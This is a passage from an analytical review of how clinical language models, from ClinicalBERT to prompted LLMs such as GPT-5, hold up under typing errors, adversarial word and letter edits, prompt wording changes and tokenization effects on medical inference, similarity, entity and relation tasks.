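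Both studies tested ClinicalBERT on MedNLI, which allows a rough comparison of random and adversarial errors. ClinicalBERT's score fell by 6.3 points with one random letter-level change and by 12.2 with four. Adversarial changes to letters lowered it by an average of 17.0 points. Part of the difference comes from the number of changes, since in one printed example the adversarial search misspelled six words in the two sentences about shortness of breath. The rest presumably comes from choosing the words that most affect the model's output.

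Moradi and Samwald relied on automatic checks to preserve meaning, and one of their examples suggests that these checks sometimes failed. The premise describes changes on a heart tracing that are typical of a STEMI, a type of heart attack, and the hypothesis is that the patient has an acute STEMI. TextFooler-style word replacement changed "acute" to "severe", and BioBERT's answer switched from entailment to neutral, which Moradi and Samwald counted as an error. But "acute" means sudden, not severe, and nothing in the premise indicates how severe the attack was, so neutral is arguably the right answer. If many edits were like this one, the word-level losses exaggerate the models' weakness.

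### Typing errors in every medical term

Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020) had compared entity recognition and semantic similarity a year earlier, in *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*. They tested the BERT models from BLUE on research text. A program found the medical terms and either swapped two letters in each, replaced one letter in each with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, or replaced the names of chemicals and diseases with synonyms from a medical vocabulary. Swapping letters turned "heart valve prosthesis" into "herat vavle protshesis". They call these edits adversarial, but they didn't search for changes that would fool the models.

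These are the scores of the BERT model with extra pretraining on research abstracts only:

| Test text | Chemicals, F1 | Diseases, F1 | Similarity, Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.901 | 0.838 | 0.829 |
| Swapped letters | 0.583 | 0.441 | 0.765 |
| Neighbouring key | 0.708 | 0.368 | 0.759 |
| Synonyms | 0.739 | 0.362 | 0.869 |

Disease recognition lost 40 points or more, compared with the six points that Moradi and colleagues measured for entity recognition after one random letter-level change. The main reason is surely that Araujo and colleagues put errors in every word the model had to find.

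Araujo and colleagues suggest that performance fell more for diseases than for chemicals because the dataset has more diseases, 5,818 against 4,409, and so more errors. This doesn't explain much, because F1 depends on the share of entities found rather than the number, and nearly every entity of both types received an error. Disease names often consist of ordinary words, so a misspelling might also make it harder to tell where the name starts and stops, but the study doesn't report those mistakes separately.

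A second BERT model, whose pretraining had also included hospital notes, had similar results for diseases. For chemicals, its scores were nearly the reverse of the first model's, at 0.728 for swapped letters and 0.578 for neighbouring keys. The study attributes this to pretraining. It seems more likely that two rows were mixed up, because otherwise training on swapped letters lowered this model's score on them from 0.728 to 0.638.

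On the similarity task, the synonyms raised the correlation by 0.04. Araujo and colleagues changed only one sentence in each pair, and they suggest that the new term was sometimes closer to the wording of the other sentence. This is possible, but BLUE's test set for this task has only 20 pairs, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Moradi and colleagues' "synonyms" lowered the correlation by 11 points in the clinical data.

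### Training on edited text

The obvious remedy is to put such errors into the training data, which researchers call adversarial training. Moradi and Samwald ran their search methods on the training sets, mixed the results with the original examples and fine-tuned the four models again from the start. The next table shows the average scores before and after, with both letter-level and word-level edits in the training data:

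| Task | Clean text, before | Clean text, after | Edited text, before | Edited text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 90.8 | 94.4 | 71.2 | 86.1 |
| Inference | 86.2 | 89.7 | 67.7 | 79.6 |
| Similarity | 87.3 | 91.2 | 68.4 | 79.1 |

The gains on edited text were 14.9 points for relations, 11.9 for inference and 10.7 for similarity. Scores on clean text also rose, by 3.5 to 3.9 points. Training on misspellings helped more with edited text, while training on replaced words helped more with clean text.

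The researchers don't say whether they searched for new edits after the retraining. An adversarial edit is specific to the model it was meant to fool, so if they reused the old test items, even a model retrained without any edited text might have done better on them. A new search might also find new weaknesses. Training a model on the same number of random typing errors, which are much easier to make, would have helped show whether the search was necessary.

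Araujo and colleagues trained models on one kind of edit at a time. After training on neighbouring-key errors, the model pretrained on abstracts alone scored 0.717 on diseases with such errors, up from 0.368, and its score on clean text hardly changed. Training on synonyms raised its score on synonyms from 0.362 to 0.814. Some of that gain may come from memorising names, because the replacements in the training and test sets came from the same vocabulary.

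They conclude that this training had no significant impact on performance with clean text. That's true for entity recognition, but after training on swapped letters, the same model's correlation on clean similarity pairs fell from 0.829 to 0.566. Twenty test pairs are too few to show whether the training is harmful, and Moradi and Samwald's much larger similarity test is better evidence that it needn't be.

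More recent work suggests that adversarial training isn't always the best method. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) replaced growing shares of the terms in biomedical text with synonyms or related concepts. When at least half the terms were replaced, models trained with masking, alone or combined with adversarial training, lost less performance than models trained only with adversarial training. With 30% of the terms replaced by synonyms, the methods performed about equally. The models were classifying publications, so the result may not carry over to any of the four tasks here.

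### Newer tests on several tasks

No study seems to have repeated the 2021 experiment on the same four clinical tasks with newer models. The closest studies introduce one kind of error into several other tasks, and the drop in performance still differs greatly from task to task.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested three families of language models on five general tasks in several languages. At a typing-error rate of 10%, the scores of Alibaba's Qwen models barely changed on XNLI, a multilingual inference test. Scores fell more on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as the maths problems in MGSM.

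Inference isn't always so resistant to errors. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) put errors into 20% of the characters in 150 items from each of three datasets. Tev1-0.8B, a small model that makes quick decisions, lost 12 points on e-SNLI, an inference dataset built on SNLI, and 16 on HANS, whose items are designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. On short descriptions of patients who needed triage, the model changed at most 3% of its answers. The study attributes this to redundancy, because a description usually contains several clues to how urgent a case is and some survive the errors, whereas an inference item may have only one.

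## General-purpose language models on the same tasks

Unlike the clinical models in the 2021 experiments, a general-purpose language model needs no training on each task, so researchers can run it unchanged on dozens of tasks. For *BRIDGE*, Wu and colleagues tested 95 models this way on 87 tasks in nine languages, with 138,472 test items. They tested each model with an instruction alone, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with five solved examples. Stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the scores are out of date. The differences in scores between tasks will probably last longer, because many come from how the tasks were designed and scored.

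### The best scores for each type of task

These are the best results with an instruction alone:

| Type of task | Main score | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Accuracy | 87.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Entity recognition | F1 | 49.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Similarity | Accuracy on six labels | 48.5 | HuatuoGPT-o1-72B |
| Event extraction (includes relations) | F1 | 31.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

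The models look very good at inference and mediocre or poor at everything else, but the rows measure quite different things.

The inference score averages results on several datasets, including MedNLI, a Russian translation of it, and pairs of medical questions with only two possible labels. It is a little higher than the 84.7% that *AMMU* lists for a fine-tuned system on MedNLI alone. It may also be better evidence that the model uses the premise. A fine-tuned model can learn the four doctors' writing habits from 11,232 training pairs, but a model given only an instruction has not been trained on those pairs unless they were in its pretraining data.

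To check for leaked test items, Wu and colleagues gave the models the first 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 tokens of an item and had them predict the next five. They counted the item as possibly leaked if at least three of the five predictions were exactly right. Most tasks showed no sign of leaks. The check can detect a model that has memorised the text, but it could easily miss one that saw the text and learned something from the labels.

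All the models did better on MedNLI than on its Russian translation, so they were not fully robust to translation, though a few mistranslated pairs may have contributed to the gap.

The similarity row is the most misleading. Guessing would score about 17%, and a rating one point away from the experts' counts as wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, scored 45.5 on similarity, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 30.2. On inference, they scored 76.0 and 85.7 respectively. GPT-3.5 Turbo probably scored higher on similarity because its ratings happened to fall closer to these experts' use of the scale, not because it assessed meaning more accurately. The MedSTS instruction explains only what 0 and 5 mean, so it doesn't show a model how the experts would assign the ratings in between.

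Event extraction covers much more than relations. In one task, the model must find every drug in a discharge summary, along with the dose, route, frequency, duration and reason, and indicate whether the drug appeared in a list. A score of 31.8 over such tasks is a poor measure of how well a model can name the relation between two marked terms. Prompted models do much better at naming these relations than at event extraction.

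### Why the entity scores are so low

Fine-tuned models have an F1 of about 0.87 to 0.90 for entities in i2b2 2010. Part of the large gap between that and the average of 49.4 comes from the other datasets in the average. Several "entity" tasks in *BRIDGE* also require a status for each entity. In a German dataset about kidney patients, the model has to copy out the entity and then choose one of nine types, one of seven degrees of certainty and one of six roles in the patient's risk. If a model got each of these four parts right 85% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all four right only 52% of the time.

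Unfamiliar annotation rules account for another part. The i2b2 instruction in *BRIDGE* defines problems, treatments and tests in a sentence each, but it leaves out the rules about where a span starts and stops. Here is an invented sentence:

> She stopped her metformin because of severe pain in the abdomen.

Under the i2b2 rules, the treatment is "her metformin" and the problem is "severe pain in the abdomen". A model that returned "metformin" and "severe pain" would have found both concepts, but its F1 under exact matching would be 0.

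When Hu, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on synthetic discharge summaries, boundary errors accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between its exact-match score and a perfect score, even with five solved examples in the prompt. The share in *BRIDGE* could be larger or smaller, since its datasets have different rules and the published averages don't separate boundary errors from missed entities.

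Scores also depend on the form of the answer. MedNLI requires a single label, while i2b2 requires a list of every entity in a discharge summary with its type, and the test notes contain about 122 entities each. A model writing a long list has many more chances to break the format, stop early or reword a phrase. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored 86.5 on inference, close to the best result, but only 12.1 on entities. A model that can tell whether a statement follows from a medical note can surely recognise more than a few diseases and drugs, so most of that failure probably comes from how it wrote its answers. Wu and colleagues found that several smaller and medical models often gave replies their scripts could not use.

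### Five examples

Solved examples can show a model some of the unwritten rules. With five of them, 91 of the 95 models had a higher average score over the whole benchmark:

| Model | Instruction only | Told to reason step by step | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.8 | 40.5 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | 51.4 |
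| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0 | 29.4 | 43.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29.0 | 24.9 | 25.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b both score 29.0 when the prompt contains only an instruction, but their scores differ by 18 points when it also includes examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro moves from fifth place to first when examples are added. A hospital using this benchmark to choose a model would therefore first have to decide whether its prompts will include examples.

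Wu and colleagues report that five randomly chosen examples substantially improved entity recognition and event extraction, and they suggest that examples clarify the definitions. This fits the idea that models score low on these tasks more because they lack the rules than because they lack medical knowledge. But five examples can't cover every rule, and they also demonstrate the format, so it is unclear whether the clearer definitions or the format helped more.

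The averages in the table are hard to interpret because they mix accuracy and F1 with a measure of word overlap for summaries and written answers. Wu and colleagues call the difference between DeepSeek-R1's average of 44.2 and its score of 92 on questions from the US medical licensing exam "sobering". Much of that difference comes from the scoring, because multiple-choice answers are marked right or wrong, while a good summary can share fewer than half its words with the reference.

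### Reasoning before answering

Six of the Qwen3 models, with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, can either answer directly or write out some reasoning first. Comparing the two modes shows what the extra reasoning does when the model and the instruction stay the same. These are the averages over the six models, with no solved examples:

| Type of task | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
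|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | 31.2 | 39.4 |
| Event extraction | 19.9 | 24.3 |
| Inference | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| Similarity | 44.5 | 38.8 |

Reasoning improved entity recognition and lowered similarity accuracy in all six models. On inference it helped some models and slightly hurt others.

The drop on similarity is surprising if the score measures understanding. It may occur because a model that reasons longer finds more clinical differences between two sentences and lowers its rating, whereas the experts' scores did not always follow medical importance. Testing this would require knowing whether the reasoning models' wrong ratings were mostly too low. If they were, a model that understands medical text better could get a worse score on this task.

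### Fine-tuning a general-purpose model

Researchers can also fine-tune a large language model on thousands of examples of a dataset's rules. *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (Peng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared this with fine-tuning BERT on five sets of clinical text, including i2b2 2010, radiology reports, and notes about patients' work and living conditions. (The first author is not the Peng who built BLUE.) An entity counted as correct only if its boundaries matched exactly.

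Two of the models come from the University of Florida. GatorTron has the same design as BERT but was trained on more than 90 billion words, many of them from hospital notes. GatorTronLlama is Meta's Llama 3.1 with further pretraining on over 100 billion words of clinical text.

| Model | Parameters | i2b2 2010 entities, F1 | Entities, average F1 | Relations, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340 million | 0.869 | 0.874 | 0.833 |
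| GatorTron-large, as a classifier | 9 billion | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.838 |
| GatorTron-large, answering questions | 9 billion | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.866 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.890 | 0.896 | 0.894 |
| GatorTronLlama | 8 billion | 0.886 | 0.898 | 0.898 |

Llama 3.1 has more than 20 times as many parameters as BERT-large and scores two points higher on i2b2 entity recognition. The difference is larger for relation extraction, but it varies by dataset. On relations between drugs and their details, BERT-large scored 0.956 and GatorTronLlama scored 0.967. On radiology reports, they scored 0.699 and 0.851.

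Only part of that improvement comes from using a newer kind of model. The classifiers tag words and judge pairs of terms, while the other versions answer questions such as whether metformin and "daily" are related. Switching GatorTron-large from classifying to answering questions raised its relation score by almost three points, although the training method changed at the same time. The extra 100 billion words of clinical text made very little difference to Llama 3.1.

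The more revealing experiment tested what happens on a dataset with unfamiliar rules. The Florida team trained GatorTronLlama on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, then repeated this for each of the four datasets with relations. They also trained it further on a few samples from the new dataset:

| Samples from the new dataset | Entities, F1 | Relations, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.360 | 0.315 |
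| 5 | 0.735 | 0.682 |
| 10 | 0.757 | 0.712 |
| 20 | 0.781 | 0.769 |

Five samples roughly doubled both scores. That is far too little text to teach a model much medicine, so most of the improvement must come from learning which entity types to mark, where to set the boundaries and how to write the answer. But five samples may still contain a lot of information. If each is a whole note, five from the drug dataset would include about 830 marked entities. Some entity types were also absent from the other three datasets.

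Peng and colleagues call this few-shot learning, but it changes the model's parameters, unlike putting five examples in a prompt. Without the training on the other three datasets, GatorTronLlama's F1 was below 0.02 for both tasks when it had no samples. A model with that much clinical pretraining presumably recognises the names of common drugs, but it had never learned to reply in the required form.

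Even after full fine-tuning, boundary errors and wrong entity types were among the most common mistakes. For example, it was a boundary error to mark "severe headache" when the answer key had only "headache", although "severe headache" would normally be right under the i2b2 rules. The generative models also sometimes listed the same entity more than once, which a classifier that tags each word cannot do.

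### GPT-5 on research texts

A stronger model doesn't necessarily follow a dataset's rules better. Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing*, tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o with zero, one and five examples. They tested entity recognition and relation extraction on research abstracts and texts about drugs, not patients' notes, and did not test inference or similarity.

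GPT-5 found chemical names with an exact-match F1 of 0.886 given no examples and 0.874 given five. The best fine-tuned system scored 0.950. For disease names, GPT-5 scored 0.691 given five examples, compared with 0.909 for the best fine-tuned system.

Hou and colleagues attribute the 22-point gap for diseases to imprecise boundaries. This is plausible because disease names often include ordinary words, such as "severe" or "familial", that one set of rules might include and another leave out. Relaxed scores would show how much of the gap this explains. Lack of medical knowledge can't easily explain it, because the same model correctly answered 95.6% of questions based on the US medical licensing exam and scored 54.8% on a harder set of expert questions, compared with 26.0% for GPT-4o.

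For relation extraction, the systems received text with the terms marked and chose the relation from a list of labels. Given five examples, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.787 on drug interactions, better than GPT-5 and almost equal to the fine-tuned system's 0.792. On relations between chemicals and proteins, GPT-5 was still about 12 points behind the best fine-tuned system. The researchers suggest that the results depend strongly on the set of labels and on how closely a model follows the prompt.

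### The instruction is also an input

A prompted model's input includes the instruction, the list of permitted answers and any solved examples, and changing any of these can change its answer even when the patient's note stays the same. Researchers can therefore perturb the instruction just as they perturb the note.

For MedNLI, *BRIDGE* asks the model to classify the "inference relation" between two statements. One could instead ask whether the second statement is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false for this patient, which is clearer and closer to what the doctors had in mind when they wrote the pairs. The correct labels would be the same. If some of the model's answers changed, the model may be unstable, or one instruction may have described the task badly. This makes the effect of rewording an instruction harder to interpret than the effect of a typing error in a note, where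 everyone agrees which version is better.

Wu and colleagues tested only one change to the instruction across all 87 tasks, which was to ask for step-by-step reasoning. This raised the average score of only 11 models, by at most 2.1 points. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points and one version of Qwen3-32B lost 6.5. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models lacked the medical knowledge to reason reliably over several steps. The Qwen3 results for entity recognition don't fit this explanation very well, since those models did better when they used their built-in reasoning mode. Longer replies may also have made it harder for some models to keep to the required format.

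### Changing the prompt, the model and the answer categories

Murin (2026) varied these choices separately in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*. The task was to fill in a form from a discharge summary, which is related to entity recognition and inference but is neither. The form had 17 questions, such as whether the patient had a kidney injury or cognitive impairment, each to be answered "yes", "no" or "not documented". "No" meant the note explicitly ruled something out, and "not documented" meant the note didn't mention it. The model also had to choose the main reason for admission from 47 categories.

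Murin ran three prompts for the same form on 1,500 summaries, using both a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and the full GPT-5.4. One prompt described the form in ordinary prose, one required the model to quote the evidence before answering, and one was a questionnaire. Both models ran with the setting that minimises random variation, so nearly all the disagreement should come from the prompts and models. The kappa values below are medians over the questions that had enough "yes" answers. The small model's agreement on admission reasons was measured on 6,500 summaries instead.

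| What changed | Three answers, kappa | "No" and "not documented" merged, kappa | Same main reason for admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with the small model | 0.69 | 0.81 | 68–74% |
| Prompt, with the full model | 0.68 | 0.91 | 88–89% |
| Model, with the same prompt | 0.32–0.43 | 0.68–0.70 | 52–54% |

Changing the model gave almost half the patients a different main reason for admission, a larger effect than changing the prompt. Murin says that changing the prompt altered the main reason in about one summary in eight, but that figure applies only to the full model. With the small model, which Murin then used on more than 300,000 summaries, a different prompt changed the main reason in roughly three in ten.

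The answer categories caused most of the disagreement on the 17 questions. 69% of the disagreements between prompts were between "no" and "not documented", and only 2% were between "yes" and "no". The models mostly agreed on what the patient had, but differed on whether the note had ruled something out or just not mentioned it. Merging those two answers, which didn't require rerunning the models, made the full model look clearly more consistent than the small one, a difference that wasn't visible with the original categories.

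This distinction is close to the one between contradiction and neutral in textual inference. A model that applies it differently for each prompt would probably also change some of its MedNLI labels when the instruction changed, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because two prompts can agree on a wrong answer and no doctor checked the forms. The prompts may also agree more than independently written ones would. During development, an automatic procedure rewrote the questionnaire where its answers differed from those of the other two prompts, which cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. The result for the two models matters in practice because a hospital's extracted data may change a great deal when a company withdraws a model and the hospital moves to its successor, even if the prompt stays the same.

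### Typing errors and missing words

There is less evidence about noisy text, and most of it concerns other tasks. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a BERT model from BLUE that the researchers fine-tuned. All three judged the sentiment of tweets and identified the type of disease in a medical abstract, but only the GPT and Llama models answered questions about a medical note.

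The researchers added typing errors to 10%, 30% or 50% of the text, replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the words with similar-sounding ones ("heal" and "heel"), or removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. They altered only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which carry most of the meaning. The prompted models received five solved examples.

The study calls the models notably robust because 56% of its 270 results improved or fell by less than 5% of the original score. This is a generous reading, since the other 44% fell by at least 5%, and 15 results fell by more than half. The results are also not independent. They come from 72 combinations of model, task and change, each with three or four scores, so a single bad combination can be counted up to four times.

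The share of stable or improved results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Stable or improved |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 43 of 108 (40%) |
| Disease in an abstract | 71 of 108 (66%) |
| Questions about a note | 37 of 54 (69%) |

Removing words did the most harm, which makes sense because a reader can often reconstruct a misspelled word but not a missing one.

The general-purpose models weren't clearly more robust than BlueBERT, the older model. On the two tasks that all three models did, 44 of BlueBERT's 72 results were stable, compared with 36 stable or improved results for the GPT model and 34 for Llama. The 15 largest drops all came from the GPT and Llama models. Fine-tuning on the task may have helped BlueBERT. A model can also look robust because its score on clean text was low, so these counts don't show which model was most accurate on damaged text.

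For textual inference, one of the four tasks, the closest result is still the multilingual typing-error study, in which Qwen models performed almost as well on general-language inference with typing errors as without them. A clinical version would put the same errors into MedNLI, i2b2 and ClinicalSTS and test a current model on them with at least two different instructions. That would separate the effect of errors in the note from the effect of an unclear request.

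## Why the same change affects the tasks differently

In the 2021 clinical experiments, one small edit per item lowered similarity scores the most and relation scores the least. Moradi and colleagues suggest that similarity scores "probably" fall because the model computes its rating from numbers that represent the text, and any change to the text changes those numbers. They suggest that relation scores "possibly" fall less because the decision depends on a few specific concepts, so the model can still get the answer right when the edit falls on another word.

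They didn't test either explanation, but later experiments have tested parts of both, mostly on other tasks. Some of the difference between the tasks also seems to come from the scoring and the datasets rather than from the models.

### Errors in key words

If a decision depends on a few key words, a typing error should do great harm in those words and little elsewhere. *Adv-BERT* (2020) reports this pattern for BERT on a different task, judging whether film reviews are positive. The researchers ranked the words in each review by how strongly the model's output depended on them, then misspelled one:

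| Misspelled word | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| The one that matters least | 91.7% |
| A random one | 86.1% |
| The one that matters most | 69.0% |

So key words matter a great deal, at least for film reviews. But they can explain why relation extraction lost the least only if random errors miss its key words more often than those in the other tasks. Moradi and colleagues don't report results by which words contained errors, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

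The best support for this explanation comes from adversarial edits. When Moradi and Samwald searched for the most harmful letter changes, performance fell slightly more on relation extraction than on inference or similarity. This would be expected if random errors usually miss the key words and a search finds them. But they used a different relation dataset, which could also explain the result.

A verb often expresses the relation, as in "caused" or "revealed", and scores fell more on relation extraction than on the other tasks when the verb disagreed with its subject. But when the program changed the verb's tense, ClinicalXLNet's score fell less on relation extraction (5.4 points) than on similarity (8.6 points).

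One of the printed errors doesn't fit the explanation well. In "Initial evaluation revealed corticate posturing was noted by the trauma team", the program deleted "initial" and "trauma". ClinicalBERT then no longer identified that the test had revealed the problem, although "evaluation", "revealed" and "posturing" remained.

### How a misspelling breaks into pieces

BERT and most later language models process text as pieces from a fixed vocabulary of common words and word fragments. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into these pieces. BERT's tokenizer takes the longest piece that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the rest of the word.

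BERT treats a common word such as "nature" as a single piece. In an example from *Noisy Text Data* (2020), the misspelling "natuee" becomes "nat", "ue" and "e". BERT learned what "nature" means from many sentences, but those sentences rarely, if ever, contained these three pieces in a row. Some errors do less damage. "Robustnesss", with an extra "s", becomes "robust", "ness" and "s", which keeps both pieces of the correct word.

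The more damaging kind seems to be more common. *CharBERT* (2020) found that removing one random letter from a noun produced completely different pieces about 78% of the time. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenizers that keep more words whole tend to be more vulnerable to such errors, because changing a single letter can break up a familiar word.

Moradi and Samwald suggested that unfamiliar pieces may explain why letter-level attacks did more harm than word-level ones. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) tested this more directly in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, first counting how many pieces an edit changes. Replacing one letter changed about three pieces (2.7 to 3.7), while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7.

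They then trained four models in the same way to compare sentences. Three split words into pieces, while the fourth, CANINE, reads one letter at a time, so a misspelling doesn't change how it splits a word. With 10% of the letters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of the similarity score it had on unaltered text, and the other three kept 53% on average. When the researchers deleted words instead, all four kept between 85% and 90%.

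*CharacterBERT* (2020) uses the clinical benchmark MedNLI to compare BERT with a version that builds each word's representation from its letters. On clean text, the two medical models scored within a point of each other. When about 40% of the words in the test set were misspelled, the letter-based model scored about five points higher.

Word pieces are therefore a well-tested explanation of why misspellings do harm, but they don't explain why the harm differs between tasks. ClinicalBERT's tokenizer splits "pnuemonia" the same way whether the model is looking for entities or rating similarity. Splitting could still affect the datasets differently if one has more words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, but nobody seems to have checked this.

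Word pieces don't explain the losses from word-level edits either. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that changed the same number of pieces, the word-level edits moved the model's representation of the text about three times as far. Misspelling a word usually leaves some clues to its meaning that deleting it would remove.

### Labels and ratings

Moradi and colleagues' first explanation is that a similarity score, being a number, moves with any change in the representation. For an inference pair, the model instead outputs a label. It computes a probability for each label and chooses the most probable one, so a small change in the probabilities affects the answer only if it crosses a decision boundary, the point at which two labels are equally probable.

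Here are invented numbers for one inference pair and one similarity pair as typing errors accumulate:

| Typing errors | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Inference answer | Similarity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Entailment | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Entailment | 4.3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Entailment | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Neutral | 3.9 |

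The inference model absorbs the first two errors and gives way at the third, while the similarity rating falls every time.

This is true of a single item, but a benchmark contains many, and some start close to a boundary. In the table, each error cuts entailment's lead over neutral by 0.20. If the model got 6% of a test's items right with a lead of less than 0.20, and one error cut each of those leads by 0.20, accuracy would fall by six points.

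Small movements in the ratings also do less harm to a correlation than one might think. Suppose a system's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and typing errors push each rating up or down at random with a standard deviation of d. The correlation r then becomes roughly

r / √(1 + d² / 1.5²)

ClinicalBERT's correlation on clean text was 0.837. With d = 0.2, it would fall only to 0.830. d would have to be about 0.7 to produce the drop of about 0.08 that Moradi and colleagues measured after one letter-level change. On these assumptions, many ratings must have moved by half a point or more, so the drop can't come only from small changes that a classifier would have absorbed. The explanation doesn't account for such large shifts from a single typing error.

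Evidence from other tasks is also divided. Tao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on clean text to sort news stories into four topics. Its accuracy was 67% both on clean stories and with 10% of the letters replaced, then fell to 46% with 30% replaced, much as the idea of a decision boundary predicts. But when they trained the same model to label film reviews as positive or negative, replacing 10% of the letters lowered its accuracy from 90% to 79%.

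Two further tasks in the companion study of everyday English are the strongest evidence against a general rule that small changes affect single-label tasks least. Moradi and Samwald found that one letter-level change lowered BERT's score by 9.8 points on similarity, but by 15.8 on sorting questions by type and 17.4 on judging film reviews, both of which ask for a single label. RoBERTa and XLNet also lost the least on similarity. Only ELMo, the letter-based model, lost less on other tasks than on similarity.

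### Measuring losses from the level of guessing

The way losses are compared may explain part of the clinical result. Comparing raw losses treats a point of accuracy, a point of F1 and a hundredth of a correlation as equal. But guessing gets 33.3% on MedNLI, so ClinicalBERT's accuracy of 82.35% on unaltered text is only 49.0 points above chance. Its average loss from one letter-level change, 6.31 points, is 12.9% of that margin.

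The next table does the same for the other tasks. It also repeats the calculation with a higher starting level, the score of a crude shortcut described earlier.

| Task | Clean score | Points lost | Guessing | Share lost above guessing | Shortcut | Share lost above shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 82.35 | 6.31 | 33.3 | 12.9% | 62.6, from the hypothesis alone | 32% |
| Similarity | 83.71 | 8.10 | 0 | 9.7% | 37, from counting shared words | 17% |
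| Entities | 73.61 | 6.11 | Taken as 0 | 8.3% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Relations | 73.17 | 4.54 | Taken as 0 | 6.2% | 47, from the types of the two terms | 17% |

When losses are measured from chance level, inference loses the most and similarity the second most. The order is the same for ClinicalXLNet and ClinicalELMo, and for ClinicalBERT's losses from word-level edits. Similarity therefore ranked first in the original comparison because inference accuracy was measured from zero, a score a working system would rarely get.

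Zero is a less certain starting level for the two tasks scored by F1. For relations, the score from guessing depends on the information used. Based on D'Souza and Ng's counts, choosing at random among the eight relations and "none" for every pair would give an F1 of about 6. The simple rule based on the types of the two terms would reach 47, and it could be called informed guessing because it doesn't use the sentence either. With 47 as the starting level, the loss on relations rises from 6.2% to 17%, and relation extraction no longer looks especially robust.

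The zero for entities assumes exact matching. If single words or partial overlaps earned credit, a model that marked everything would score well above zero. Moradi and colleagues describe their measure as an "entity-level" F1 averaged over all unique entities, which doesn't specify how they treated partial matches.

The shortcut figures are rough because D'Souza and Ng's counts cover all the available notes, not just the test notes, and because typing errors would damage some of the shortcuts too. Still, neither calculation reproduces the original order of the four tasks.

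The choice of starting level also matters for newer models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* concludes that inference is more robust than tasks that require several steps of reasoning. These are the accuracies it reports for one of Google's Gemma models:

| Task | Guessing | 10% of words misspelled | 70% of words misspelled | Share lost above guessing |
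|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | 33.3 | 55.8 | 43.2 | 56% |
| Maths problems (MGSM) | About 0 | 53.8 | 38.8 | 28% |

The model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing on inference, but little more than a quarter on maths. Inference looks slightly more robust only when the raw drops are compared, at 12.6 points against 15.0 for maths. This is only one model, tested in four languages, and its inference accuracy was low to begin with, but the result does show how easily a task with few possible answers can look robust.

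### One error in a short or a long text

One misspelled word is a larger share of a short text than of a long one. Peng and colleagues give average sentence lengths of 11.9 words for MedNLI, 24.8 for i2b2 and 25.8 for MedSTS. The MedNLI figure seems to average premises and hypotheses, since a premise and its hypothesis together have about 25 words. A similarity pair has about 52. One error would affect about 4% of the words in an inference pair or a relation sentence, but about 2% of those in a similarity pair.

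Length therefore can't explain why similarity lost the most, and correcting for it would widen the raw gap. ClinicalBERT lost 10.3 points on similarity with up to two letter-level changes and 6.3 points on inference with one, a comparison that makes the density of errors roughly equal. As shares of the model's margin over guessing, the losses are nearly the same, at 12.2% and 12.9%. The comparison is approximate because Moradi and colleagues used the 2019 similarity data, whose sentences may have a different average length. They also don't say whether the limit on changes applied to a whole pair or to each sentence in it.

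The entity task is harder to interpret. EBM PICO's test set has 200 abstracts, each far longer than a sentence. If each abstract had 20 marked spans and a single typing error spoiled one of them, F1 would fall by only about five points from a perfect score. The loss would probably be smaller, because many random errors would spoil nothing. The measured loss of 6.1 points therefore suggests that the program added an error to each sentence rather than to each abstract, though the paper doesn't say so. If it did add only one error per abstract, entity recognition would be by far the most fragile of the four tasks.

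Setting the number of errors as a share of the words avoids this problem. The multilingual study used shares of 10%, 40% and 70%. Its program was more likely to choose long words, because people misspell those more often, and it left numbers unchanged so that the correct answers to the maths problems would stay the same. A clinical version would need the same rule for doses and test results, because a typing error that turns "5 mg" into "6 mg" can change the correct answer.

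### Notes, abstracts and placeholders

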